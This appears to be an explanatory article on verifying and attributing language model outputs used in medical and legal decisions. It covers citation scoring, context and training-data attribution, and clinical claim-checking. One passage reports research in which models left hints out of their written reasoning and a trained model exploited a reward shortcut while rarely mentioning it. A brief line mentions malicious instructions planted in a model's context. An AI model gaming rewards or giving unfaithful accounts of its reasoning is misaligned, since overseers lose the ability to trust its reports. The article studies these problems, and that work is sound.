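# Verifying and attributing language model outputs used for decisions in medicine and law

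## What changes when a model recommends instead of recognises

Doctors and lawyers now use language models, which are computer programs that produce text, for work that ends in a decision, such as choosing a drug, planning the follow-up to a scan or arguing a motion in court. Decision support is output that recommends or ranks actions for a professional, who makes the decision. Before relying on it, the professional has to verify it, which means checking whether it is true, supported and permitted. Attribution connects an output to its sources or causes. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and bear its consequences.

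Earlier AI systems in medicine mostly did the narrower task of recognition, where the output is a label or a reading that an evaluator can score against a known answer. Finding a fracture on an X-ray is the usual example. Specialists agree on the right answer for a few thousand images, the program labels the same images, and the evaluator counts the disagreements. This gives an error rate that a hospital can compare with that of its own radiologists.

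### Why a recommendation has no answer key

Diagnosis often resembles recognition. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a classification task that often has a single right answer, whereas management, the choice of tests and treatments, may not have one. The paper's example is a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper lobe of a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back. A scheduled outpatient biopsy makes sense if the health system can organise one reliably, a PET scan if the patient is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging if life expectancy is short. Knowing that the nodule has a high chance of being malignant is therefore only the first step towards a plan.

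The same team then graded answers of this kind in a trial that ran from November 2023 to April 2024. Each of 92 physicians worked through up to five written cases, half of the physicians with GPT-4 and half with their usual references only. For each case, a panel of five experts drew up a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Physicians with GPT-4 earned an average of 43.0% of the points, compared with 35.7% for those without it. These scores are not error rates, and the researchers warn against reading 40% as a pass or a fail. The rubrics also did not deduct points for wrong answers, so a plan could earn points and still contain a harmful step. In the published version of the trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the team rated harm separately and found the potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses with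 GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

Patient outcomes are a poor way to check a recommendation, because they may take years to appear and are known only for the option the patient received. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, when they built a training environment from the records of 950 patients. The records showed each oncologist's choice, which may not have been the only defensible one, but not how the patient would have fared on a different regimen. Agreement with the record therefore doesn't show that a recommendation was the best one. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) reports that its system's top-ranked class of treatment matched the recorded one for all five ovarian cancer patients compared. The developers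 took this as a sign that the system stays close to ordinary practice, not as evidence that the recorded treatments were the best ones.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well, then trains it further to follow instructions, typically using human ratings. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content equally fluently, and that the wording does not reliably show which is which.

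A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations that conflict with facts about the world from those that are unfaithful to the material the model was given. If a summary of a patient's chart mentions a smoking history that the chart does not contain, the summary is unfaithful even if the patient does smoke. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) also uses the standard legal example, a court case that does not exist.

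Part of the explanation lies in the difference between recognising and generating. An image classifier learns from photographs that carry the label "cat" or "dog", whereas the text in a language model's first stage of training carries no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the contrast. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, connect the two tasks mathematically. Take a mixture of statements, half valid and half random errors, and use the language model as a recogniser: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The theorem is that

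error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − two correction terms.

The corrections are small when possible wrong statements far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model can learn to recognise correct spelling because spelling follows patterns, so it rarely gets spelling wrong. It can't do the same for birthdays, which follow no pattern. One result, for a simplified setting, is that the hallucination rate for such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

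These bounds describe a model after its first stage of training, and later stages and added tools lower the hallucination rate. But they suggest that errors are more likely on facts that rarely appear in the training data, such as a drug interaction known from one case report or a ruling that hardly anyone has cited. Sharpton and colleagues report that hallucination seems more common on obscure topics, though they call the evidence unsettled.

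Retrieval-augmented generation is the most familiar remedy. A search program fetches documents that bear on the question, the system adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with citations. This helps because the answer has identifiable sources. Someone still has to check the answer against those sources, since the model can misread a document even when the search finds the right one.

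### Two outputs taken apart

Checking an output means checking each of its claims, the smallest statements that someone can judge true or supported on their own. Even a short recommendation contains several claims, and they need different evidence. The table below shows an invented recommendation for an invented patient, with one sentence per row. In it, eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and ACE inhibitors and ARBs are two related classes of blood pressure drug.

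| Sentence in the output | Kind | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 58 and has chronic kidney disease, with an eGFR of 48 and urine albumin of 120 mg/g. | Fact about the case | His record and the laboratory reports, with their dates |
| His blood pressure averaged 148/92 over three visits. | Fact about the case | The readings, and the arithmetic |
| The 2025 American guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both, for adults with hypertension, an eGFR below 60 and urine albumin of 30 mg/g or more. | Statement from a source | The passage in the guideline, and a search for any later version |
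| At 140/90 or above, it favours starting two drugs of different classes in a single pill. | Statement from a source | The same |
| Both provisions fit this patient, so an ACE inhibitor is suitable for him. | Inference | Everything else in his record that might rule the drug out |
| Start an ACE inhibitor with a calcium channel blocker, and recheck his kidney function in two weeks. | Recommendation | A clinician's comparison with the alternatives and, later, his response |

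The two statements about the guideline paraphrase real guidance. *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* includes the kidney provision, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* includes the preference for a single pill. AJMC's *Prevention early intervention highlighted in updated high blood pressure guidelines* lists four main classes of drug, and another doctor could follow the guideline and still pair an ARB with a diuretic for the same man.

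Suppose an old discharge letter in his file mentions angioedema, a swelling of the face and throat that can block the airway. *Current Management of Resistant Hypertension in Patients with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* lists a history of angioedema, whatever its cause, as a reason not to give an ACE inhibitor. Every fact in the table is still true, and anyone who looked up the guideline would find that the output reports it correctly. But the advice is dangerous, because the error is in the inference, which has no citation to check.

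A paragraph from a legal brief comes apart in much the same way. The client, the case and the ruling here are all invented:

> Ms Ortega called her landlord about the broken stair on 3 March and fell on it on 19 March. In *Harlan v. Pike Street Holdings*, the court of appeals held that a landlord with notice of a defect must repair it within a reasonable time. Sixteen days is longer than a reasonable time to repair one stair. The court should therefore deny the landlord's request to dismiss the claim.

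A lawyer could verify the dates from telephone records and sworn statements. She could search a database of court decisions to see whether *Harlan* exists, then read the opinion to see whether the court held what the brief reports. The sentence about sixteen days is an inference that no single document settles, so she would look at how courts have treated similar delays. The last sentence is the recommendation to the judge.

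Suppose *Harlan* is real and the brief describes it accurately, but the tenant in that case had written to the landlord, and the court relied on a lease that required written notice. Ms Ortega telephoned. If her lease has the same clause, her argument fails even though the citation is correct. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to notice this, but the patient with the discharge letter has nobody in that role.

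### Three levels of checking

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Ashoo (2026), divides the work into three steps that apply to both medical and legal output.

1. Does the source exist, and does it contain what the output attributes to it?
2. Did the model interpret the source correctly, including its limits, its exclusions and the strength of its evidence?
3. Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence together, and does it suit this patient or client?

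A reader can start by following the reference to the cited passage and checking for claim support, which means that the passage is enough by itself to establish the claim. A citation alone does not guarantee this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes some of the ways claim support can fail, such as when a system cites a relevant paper but misstates its conclusion or omits a qualification, and concludes that checkers must examine each claim individually.

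Interpretation takes longer to check because the reader has to understand the source. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examined how AI agents searched the literature and wrote up their conclusions. Some agents turned findings of "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, even after retrieving the review that contained the cautious finding. In 6 of 20 logs, the errors began when agents selected sources, because they used older studies in place of newer and better ones, or studies outside the scope of the question. Checking only that each cited study existed would not have caught these errors.

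Both invented examples fail at the third level. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that in medicine generally, a checker has to establish that a fact is correct, clinically applicable and valid in the context at hand. Omissions are the hardest case, because checking each claim in turn will not find care that the output never mentions. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) warns that a recommendation can be partly correct and still unsafe, and proposes that evaluators measure missing care alongside factual accuracy.

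Ashoo observes that a physician who reads the studies, weighs them and forms a conclusion has redone most of the work the model was supposed to save. Sharpton and colleagues suggest matching the effort of checking to the risk, which they judge by how easily the output can be checked, how expert the reader is and how serious an error would be. That is sensible advice for their intended reader, a researcher summarising papers, but it saves less work on a prescription, where an error is nearly always serious.

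### Automated checkers and their errors

Software therefore does much of the checking. Often it is a model judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) prints the instructions for one. The judge receives a clinical action and a model's full response, and must output 1 if a reasonable clinician would conclude that the response recommends the action as part of its own plan, and 0 otherwise. This turns the evaluation of open-ended text back into something like a recognition task, but the judge detects only whether the response recommends the action, not whether the recommendation is wise.

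Other judges grade quality. The one Chen and colleagues use sees the whole exchange and the oncologist's documented plan, and gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing a regimen and reasoning from the evidence. The score is the total divided by 15, minus penalties for badly formed requests and for never reaching a recommendation. A clinically equivalent regimen can earn substantial credit, which reduces the problem of having several defensible answers, but the standard for comparison is still one oncologist's decision.

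A judge is a language model, and Sharpton and colleagues note that models tend to favour their own outputs, so evaluators need to compare its grades with those of people. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Google researchers and the medical publisher BMJ calibrated a judge against clinicians and used it to grade models' answers to 4,561 open-ended scenarios. The models showed clear gaps in treatment planning and in adapting to updated or international guidance.

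A checker's recall is the share of real errors it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of correct items it wrongly flags. Suppose a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate reviews 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong. It catches 40 of the errors and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct claims, so about seven flags in ten are false alarms, and a reviewer may well stop taking them seriously. The 10 missed errors reach the reviewer unflagged, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough.

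### Verification, attribution and accountability

People sometimes offer one of these in place of another, most often a list of sources instead of a check. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which names a source that supports a claim whether or not the model used it, from contributive attribution, which identifies the text or training data that caused the output. Neither kind would have revealed the discharge letter. A reader also can't get the causes by asking the model, because its explanation of its advice is more generated text and, as Ashoo points out, may not describe how it reached its conclusion.

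Verification can show that a claim is false without showing why the model produced it, and Worledge and colleagues note that this leaves developers with little information for correcting the model. When several options are defensible, verification can rule out the bad ones, but someone still has to choose among the rest and take responsibility for the choice.

In medicine, the doctor is usually responsible for a decision based on a model's recommendation. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, said in April 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In the same policy, Ashoo notes, the Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. Under this rule, a harmed patient knows whom to hold responsible, but the rule does not make the recommendation correct or give the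 doctor a new way to check it.

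## Tracing an output to its sources and causes

Suppose the advice on blood pressure had told the doctor to start an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together. The guideline recommends one or the other but not both, so the doctor can reject the sentence. A developer also needs to know whether the model misread the guideline or repeated an old article from its training data, because the two faults need different fixes.

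The doctor is looking for corroborative attribution and the developer for contributive attribution. Worledge and colleagues list three tests for corroboration, from strictest to loosest: the source contains the same words as the claim, the claim paraphrases the source, or the claim follows logically from the source. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a person had written it. Contributive attribution always concerns one model and depends on whether its output would have been different if the developer had left a given document out of the training data.

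*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to the context, the text a system gives the model along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, this is often more practical than searching the training data, because the retrieved passages are few and the reader can open them. It also helps with the error above, since contributive attribution can identify the passage the model misread even when corroborative attribution finds nothing.

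Some decisions require knowing both which sources support an output and which training data influenced it. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a lawyer asks a model to draft a rental contract. She needs sources that show whether each clause complies with local law, and those may be newer than the training data. She may also want to know whether the model borrowed its wording from contracts written for another state. Similarly, a hospital would check a summary of clinical notes against the notes themselves, but it would also have reason to monitor the model more closely if irrelevant training documents strongly influenced the summaries.

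### Three ways to attach citations

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, reports that 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents retrieve passages before the model writes, while 18% write first and look for evidence afterwards. When the passages come first, the system can number them and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence.

In the second approach, the model drafts its answer and a separate step then finds a source for each sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ChatGPT answered from memory, and a search program attached the closest passage to each sentence. The citations fully supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model was given passages to answer from. Yet the answers were almost as accurate, scoring 38.3% against 40.4%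 on the benchmark's correctness measure. The model often wrote correct sentences that resembled none of the retrieved passages, so a missing source is weak evidence that a claim is false.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, nevertheless recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes work. They tested stronger versions of this approach, including one that searches repeatedly and verifies each citation. On questions from Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the best of these found 75% of the expected sources, while the best method that cited during writing found 37%. The choice was less clear on a fact-checking dataset, where citing during writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but found fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%).

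Nearly all these tests used one small model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Human annotators also found citations that were invented, or outside the set of expected sources, in 37% of the outputs with later citations and 41% of the others. At either rate, a lawyer would have to open every source before filing a brief.

The third approach starts with quotations. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

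1. The model selects short passages from the documents, word for word.
2. It groups them, with one group for each planned sentence.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group.

The selected passages then serve as the citations. In long answers to questions, this method cut the cited text from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 65 and raised the share of fully supported sentences from 49.8% to 78.7%. In summaries of several news articles, that share fell from 88.7% to 79.5%, perhaps because a whole article is more likely than a short extract to contain the support. The shorter citations cut the work of human fact-checking by more than half. However, the selection can omit a necessary qualification. If the model selects "an ACE inhibitor or an ARB" and drops "but not both", its sentence will match the quotation but misreport the guideline.

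Citations can also hide an error as text passes through a system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes through a research system in which several AI agents share the work. In one case, the agent doing the research invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands, and cited the real documentation as its source. In another, a later agent restated a fabrication in vaguer language but kept its citations, leaving fewer details that a reader could check against the sources.

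### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, called ALCE, gave researchers a standard way to score citations automatically. It uses an entailment model, a program that takes a passage and a statement and outputs 1 if the passage establishes the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark defines two scores:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences with full support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, establish it. Otherwise it scores 0. This is a different quantity from the recall of an error checker.
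- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that the passage can't establish the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it. Otherwise it scores 1.

The table applies these rules to an invented four-sentence answer about the case of *Harlan*, with passages A to D.

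| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord with notice of a defect must repair it within a reasonable time. | A states this rule. | 1 | A: 1 |
| The tenant in *Harlan* wrote to the landlord, and her lease required written notice. | B describes the letter. C quotes the lease. | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| The court decided *Harlan* in 2014. | D gives the date. A doesn't mention it. | 1 | D: 1, A: 0 |
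| A telephone call is sufficient notice under any lease. | B describes the letter. | 0 | B: 0 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3/4, or 75%. Four of the six citations score 1, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. B and C both count in the second sentence because it needs both of them for support.

The unsupported sentence is the one that matters to Ms Ortega, because she telephoned her landlord. An answer that got the year wrong and the rule about telephone calls right would have the same recall. The scores also treat a passage that establishes half a sentence as irrelevant if another citation establishes all of it.

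ALCE's automatic scores agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) surveys later work that replaces the entailment model with a model judge or divides sentences into claims before scoring them. Dividing a sentence matters when it contains both a supported fact and an unsupported one, because ALCE can only give the whole sentence a 0.

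### Estimating what caused a statement

A passage can support a claim without having influenced what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the retrieved passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from its training and then cites a passage that happens to agree. A citation to a source found after the draft is complete can't be faithful in this sense, because the model wrote its answer without that source.

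The simplest test for a cause is to remove the passage. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so a researcher can calculate how probable the original statement is with the passage and without it. The effect of the passage is

log probability with the passage − log probability without it.

A large drop suggests that the statement depended on the passage. Suppose the model writes that the guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both, and cites the guideline. The search also found a hospital leaflet that repeats the recommendation. The table gives invented probabilities of this sentence for two models, one that relies on the passages and one that learned the recommendation in training.

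| Text supplied | Model that relies on the passages | Model that learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and leaflet | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leaflet only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Guideline only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.88 |

The guideline fully supports the sentence, but removing it changes nothing in either model (the drop is log 0.90 − log 0.90 = 0). The first model still has the leaflet, which is enough without the guideline, and the second needs neither document. Removing both documents distinguishes the models, with a drop of about 1.79 in the first and 0.02 in the second, in natural logarithms.

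With dozens of passages there are too many combinations to try them all. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, tries a random selection:

1. Remove a random set of passages or sentences and calculate the probability *p* of the original statement. Repeat this with other random sets.
2. Convert each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas *p* has to stay between 0 and 1.
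3. Fit a linear model that predicts this number by adding a weight for every passage present. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, since a few sentences usually account for a statement.
4. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

In one example, 32 such removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, compared with the 98 needed to remove each sentence individually.

A linear fit to all four rows of the table, without the push towards zero, gives the guideline and the leaflet a weight of about 1.97 each in the first model and 0.10 each in the second. These weights are more informative than the two zeros from removing one document at a time. But when the first model has neither document, the fit predicts a probability of 0.32 instead of the true 0.15, because a sum of weights can't represent that either document alone is enough.

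Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores help with verification. They gave a model only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its earlier answer was correct. The model separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the whole context. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time. A reviewer could use scores like these to choose the few sentences to read first.

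### How often citations misstate the cause

Removing passages worked much less well in a test where it was known whether the model had used them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it must have used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it must have answered from memory.

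Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The rate depends on the edit. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

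The researchers then tested whether other methods could identify which claims the model had drawn from memory, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the only model they tried it with. The researchers suggest this is because removing a passage, as ContextCite does, takes away support for every possible date at once, whereas editing it makes the model choose between two. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the date, and averaged 0.79. Even these mostly detected whether the model could have produced the date without the passages. One model could produce the date from its training alone for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

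Checks of whether a source supports a claim also did no better than chance. This is partly because the checkers missed disagreements that a careful reader would have noticed, since the edit had removed the original date from every passage. But when the claim and its source agree, as they do in ordinary use, comparing them can't show whether the claim came from the source.

A model can also change which source it cites while giving the same answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still there. Citations switched in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of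 questions that draw on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set that draws on other web pages.

Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57% in 2024, but did not subtract the cases in which the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan subtracted those cases. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement in how faithfully the agents cited. This makes sense, since the reward is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

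These experiments used short factual questions, and the recent ones used small open models. Larger models may behave differently, and outsiders can't run the same probability tests on many commercial systems because the probabilities aren't available. An evaluator can still remove documents and check whether the output text changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this, and it gives separate scores for whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the text.

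### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the mechanism that produces citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied intermediate results from one run into the other and measured how this changed the likelihood of starting a citation relative to ending the sentence. If copying one component's output brings the citation back, that component helps produce the citation.

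One example pairs a question about the capital of Uganda with a document that reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The first layer of the network processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result forward to the same word in the question, where it signals that the document and the question are about the same thing. Many components in the middle layers add to this signal, and later layers combine it into a decision. Disrupting one of the middle components could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce it alone.

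The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may happen alongside answering rather than result from it. If medical questions work the same way, the model could cite a passage that merely names the right drug.

The researchers also restored over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the components they had found, and removed 9 of 13 wrong ones by weakening them. On harder questions that need several documents, however, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right set only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The study covers one small model and didn't map how that model produces its answers, so we don't yet know whether citing and answering share components.

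### Tracing to training data

When a model answers from memory, the cause lies in its training data. The most direct way to test whether a document influenced the answer would be to retrain the model without it, but this costs far too much to repeat for every candidate, so researchers use estimates. Influence functions estimate how the model's predictions would change if it were trained without one example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output instead. It adjusts the model towards the output, and separately away from it, and measures which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. The paper still calls finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

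One difficulty is deciding what counts as a change in the output. Most methods measure the change in the model's loss, a number that reflects how badly it predicts a text. Worledge and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't capture what a text means. If a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers" but would have answered "3,475,000 meters" without a certain document, its loss may change although the fact doesn't. The researchers propose comparing the content of the two answers instead, which nobody had done for language models as of 2023.

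A training document may also score highly because it shares a feature with the question that merely tends to occur with the feature of interest, as *Under the Influence* (2026) warns. For example, a document on kidney disease might score highly because it is written like a guideline, even though it contains nothing about the drug in question.

Other tools look for training text that resembles the output. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built at the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an output that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text. Exact matching is fast, but it misses passages whose wording has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, where it trailed a competing method by 30 to 45 percentage points on longer extracts. *Scaling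 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches for training text with a similar meaning, which handles paraphrase better, but it describes the result as a proxy and not a causal account.

These tools are most convincing when they agree. If a training document matches the output exactly and also has a high influence score, that is good evidence that the model memorised the document, which matters for copyright and patients' privacy. Developers can also use the tools to find documents to inspect after a wrong answer, such as outdated advice about a drug. A single score is weaker evidence in a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that one family of methods may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that favours their claim.

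Most doctors and lawyers can't use these tracing methods directly, because they require the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. Even a perfect trace would not show that the source document was correct.

### The model's own account of its reasoning

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the model writes itself. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like a record of how they reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether it is one by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that an expert favours a certain option, or the answer hidden in the data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present, the hint had very probably affected its answer, so an accurate account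 of its reasoning should mention the hint.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The model learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the shortcut in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are old by now, and they could answer the questions without writing much down. On a harder problem, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, which would give the text a larger causal role.

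*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applies this kind of test to commercial models answering questions in the style of medical licensing exams. It inserts hints and checks for a bias towards certain answer positions. It also blanks out the steps of a model's explanation one at a time and asks the question again. If this changes the answer for one step out of five, the explanation has a causal density of 20%. The paper also measures how often removing a step makes a right answer wrong and how often it corrects a wrong one.

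A low causal density is ambiguous for the same reason as the zeros in the guideline example. A step may have no effect because the model ignored it, or because another step contains the same information. Spoiled and repaired answers are easier to interpret because they identify steps that affected the result. A repaired answer also points the developer to a specific piece of bad reasoning.

Written reasoning is still useful if the reader treats it as an argument to check, not as an account of what the model did. If it mentions a hint or a doubtful source, that is a good reason to look more closely, but the model may also have been influenced by one it didn't mention. The reasoning can also state assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, so the reader can check them. If the reasoning for the patient with high blood pressure includes "no history of angioedema", the doctor can look that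 up and find that the old discharge letter contradicts it. A lawyer can likewise check "the lease allows notice by telephone" against the lease. Both can do this without knowing whether the sentence affected the advice.

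## Checking medical claims against guidelines and patient records

A doctor who looks up one assumption in an old discharge letter is checking a single claim by hand. Claim-checking software tries to do this for every claim in an answer, usually in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Search for evidence on each claim, in guidelines or in the patient's record.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
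4. Combine the verdicts into a score, a list of warnings or a corrected answer.

### Splitting the answer and finding evidence

In the blood pressure example, the sentence about kidney disease contains at least two claims: that these patients should have an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, and that they shouldn't have both. When the software separates these claims, it has to keep the conditions attached to each one. For example, "The guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB" omits kidney disease, so it is broader than what the model wrote.

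A language model usually splits the text into claims, and it can introduce errors. In an example from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a hospital summary reported that several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, had found no sign of three conditions. The model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't detect.

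Some systems also discard claims classified as not worth checking. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a data set of 7,409 claims from a model's answers to Chinese medical questions. Its filtering step kept a claim that drugs like omeprazole reduce stomach acid and dropped one that a hot-water bottle eases stomach pain. Discarding claims saves work, but the system will miss any errors in them.

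In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built all four steps into a system for answering questions about cancer. GPT-4o answers from guidelines, splits its answer into a median of seven facts, and searches the guidelines again for each one. It then labels each fact true or false, rewrites the false ones in up to three rounds, and revises the answer to match. Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages behind the original answer, probably because a passage that fits the question may not cover every detail of the answer.

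Medical reviewers then looked for errors that the system had missed. Its recall was 78% on the 50 questions that the researchers used to tune the prompts, but fell to 47% on 60 new questions and 46% on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The false positive rate on both new sets was 1% or less. A doctor should therefore take a flag from the system seriously, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the system missed more than half of the errors in both new sets. Its corrections improved half of the tumour board answers and made 7.5% of them worse.

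The balance between missed errors and false alarms depends partly on the prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, recall was 44% and 95% of the flags were correct. With four examples, recall rose to 78%, but only 61% of the flags were correct. The researchers chose the four-example prompt because the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms but would not receive errors that had not been flagged.

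### Validating a model judge

To validate their model judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 70 claims paired with their supporting quotations. Two of the authors labelled each pair without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge had called 30 of the pairs fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. A random sample would have contained very few pairs in the "neither" category.

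The first annotator agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70 pairs, or 91.4%. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judge and the annotator use each label. The annotator chose "fully" 34 times, "partially" 28 times and "neither" 8 times, so chance agreement is (30 × 34 + 30 × 28 + 10 × 8) / 70², or about 0.396. Kappa is then (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for the second annotator was 0.81. In every disagreement, the annotator saw more support than the judge, so this judge is probably a little strict.

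Kappa is hard to interpret when almost every item has the same label. The four physicians who rated the new questions for Vladika and colleagues all agreed in 85% of cases, but their kappa (a version for several raters) was only 0.16. Nearly all the system's verdicts were right, so the agreement expected by chance was very high. It helps to report the raw agreement and the full table of disagreements alongside kappa.

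Validation can also test whether the judge favours text by other models. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician who didn't know the source of each diagnosis agreed with the judge in 96.5% of 200 cases. The judge showed no sign of favouring either source in 37 patients who each had one diagnosis from the AI system and one from a human, though a moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

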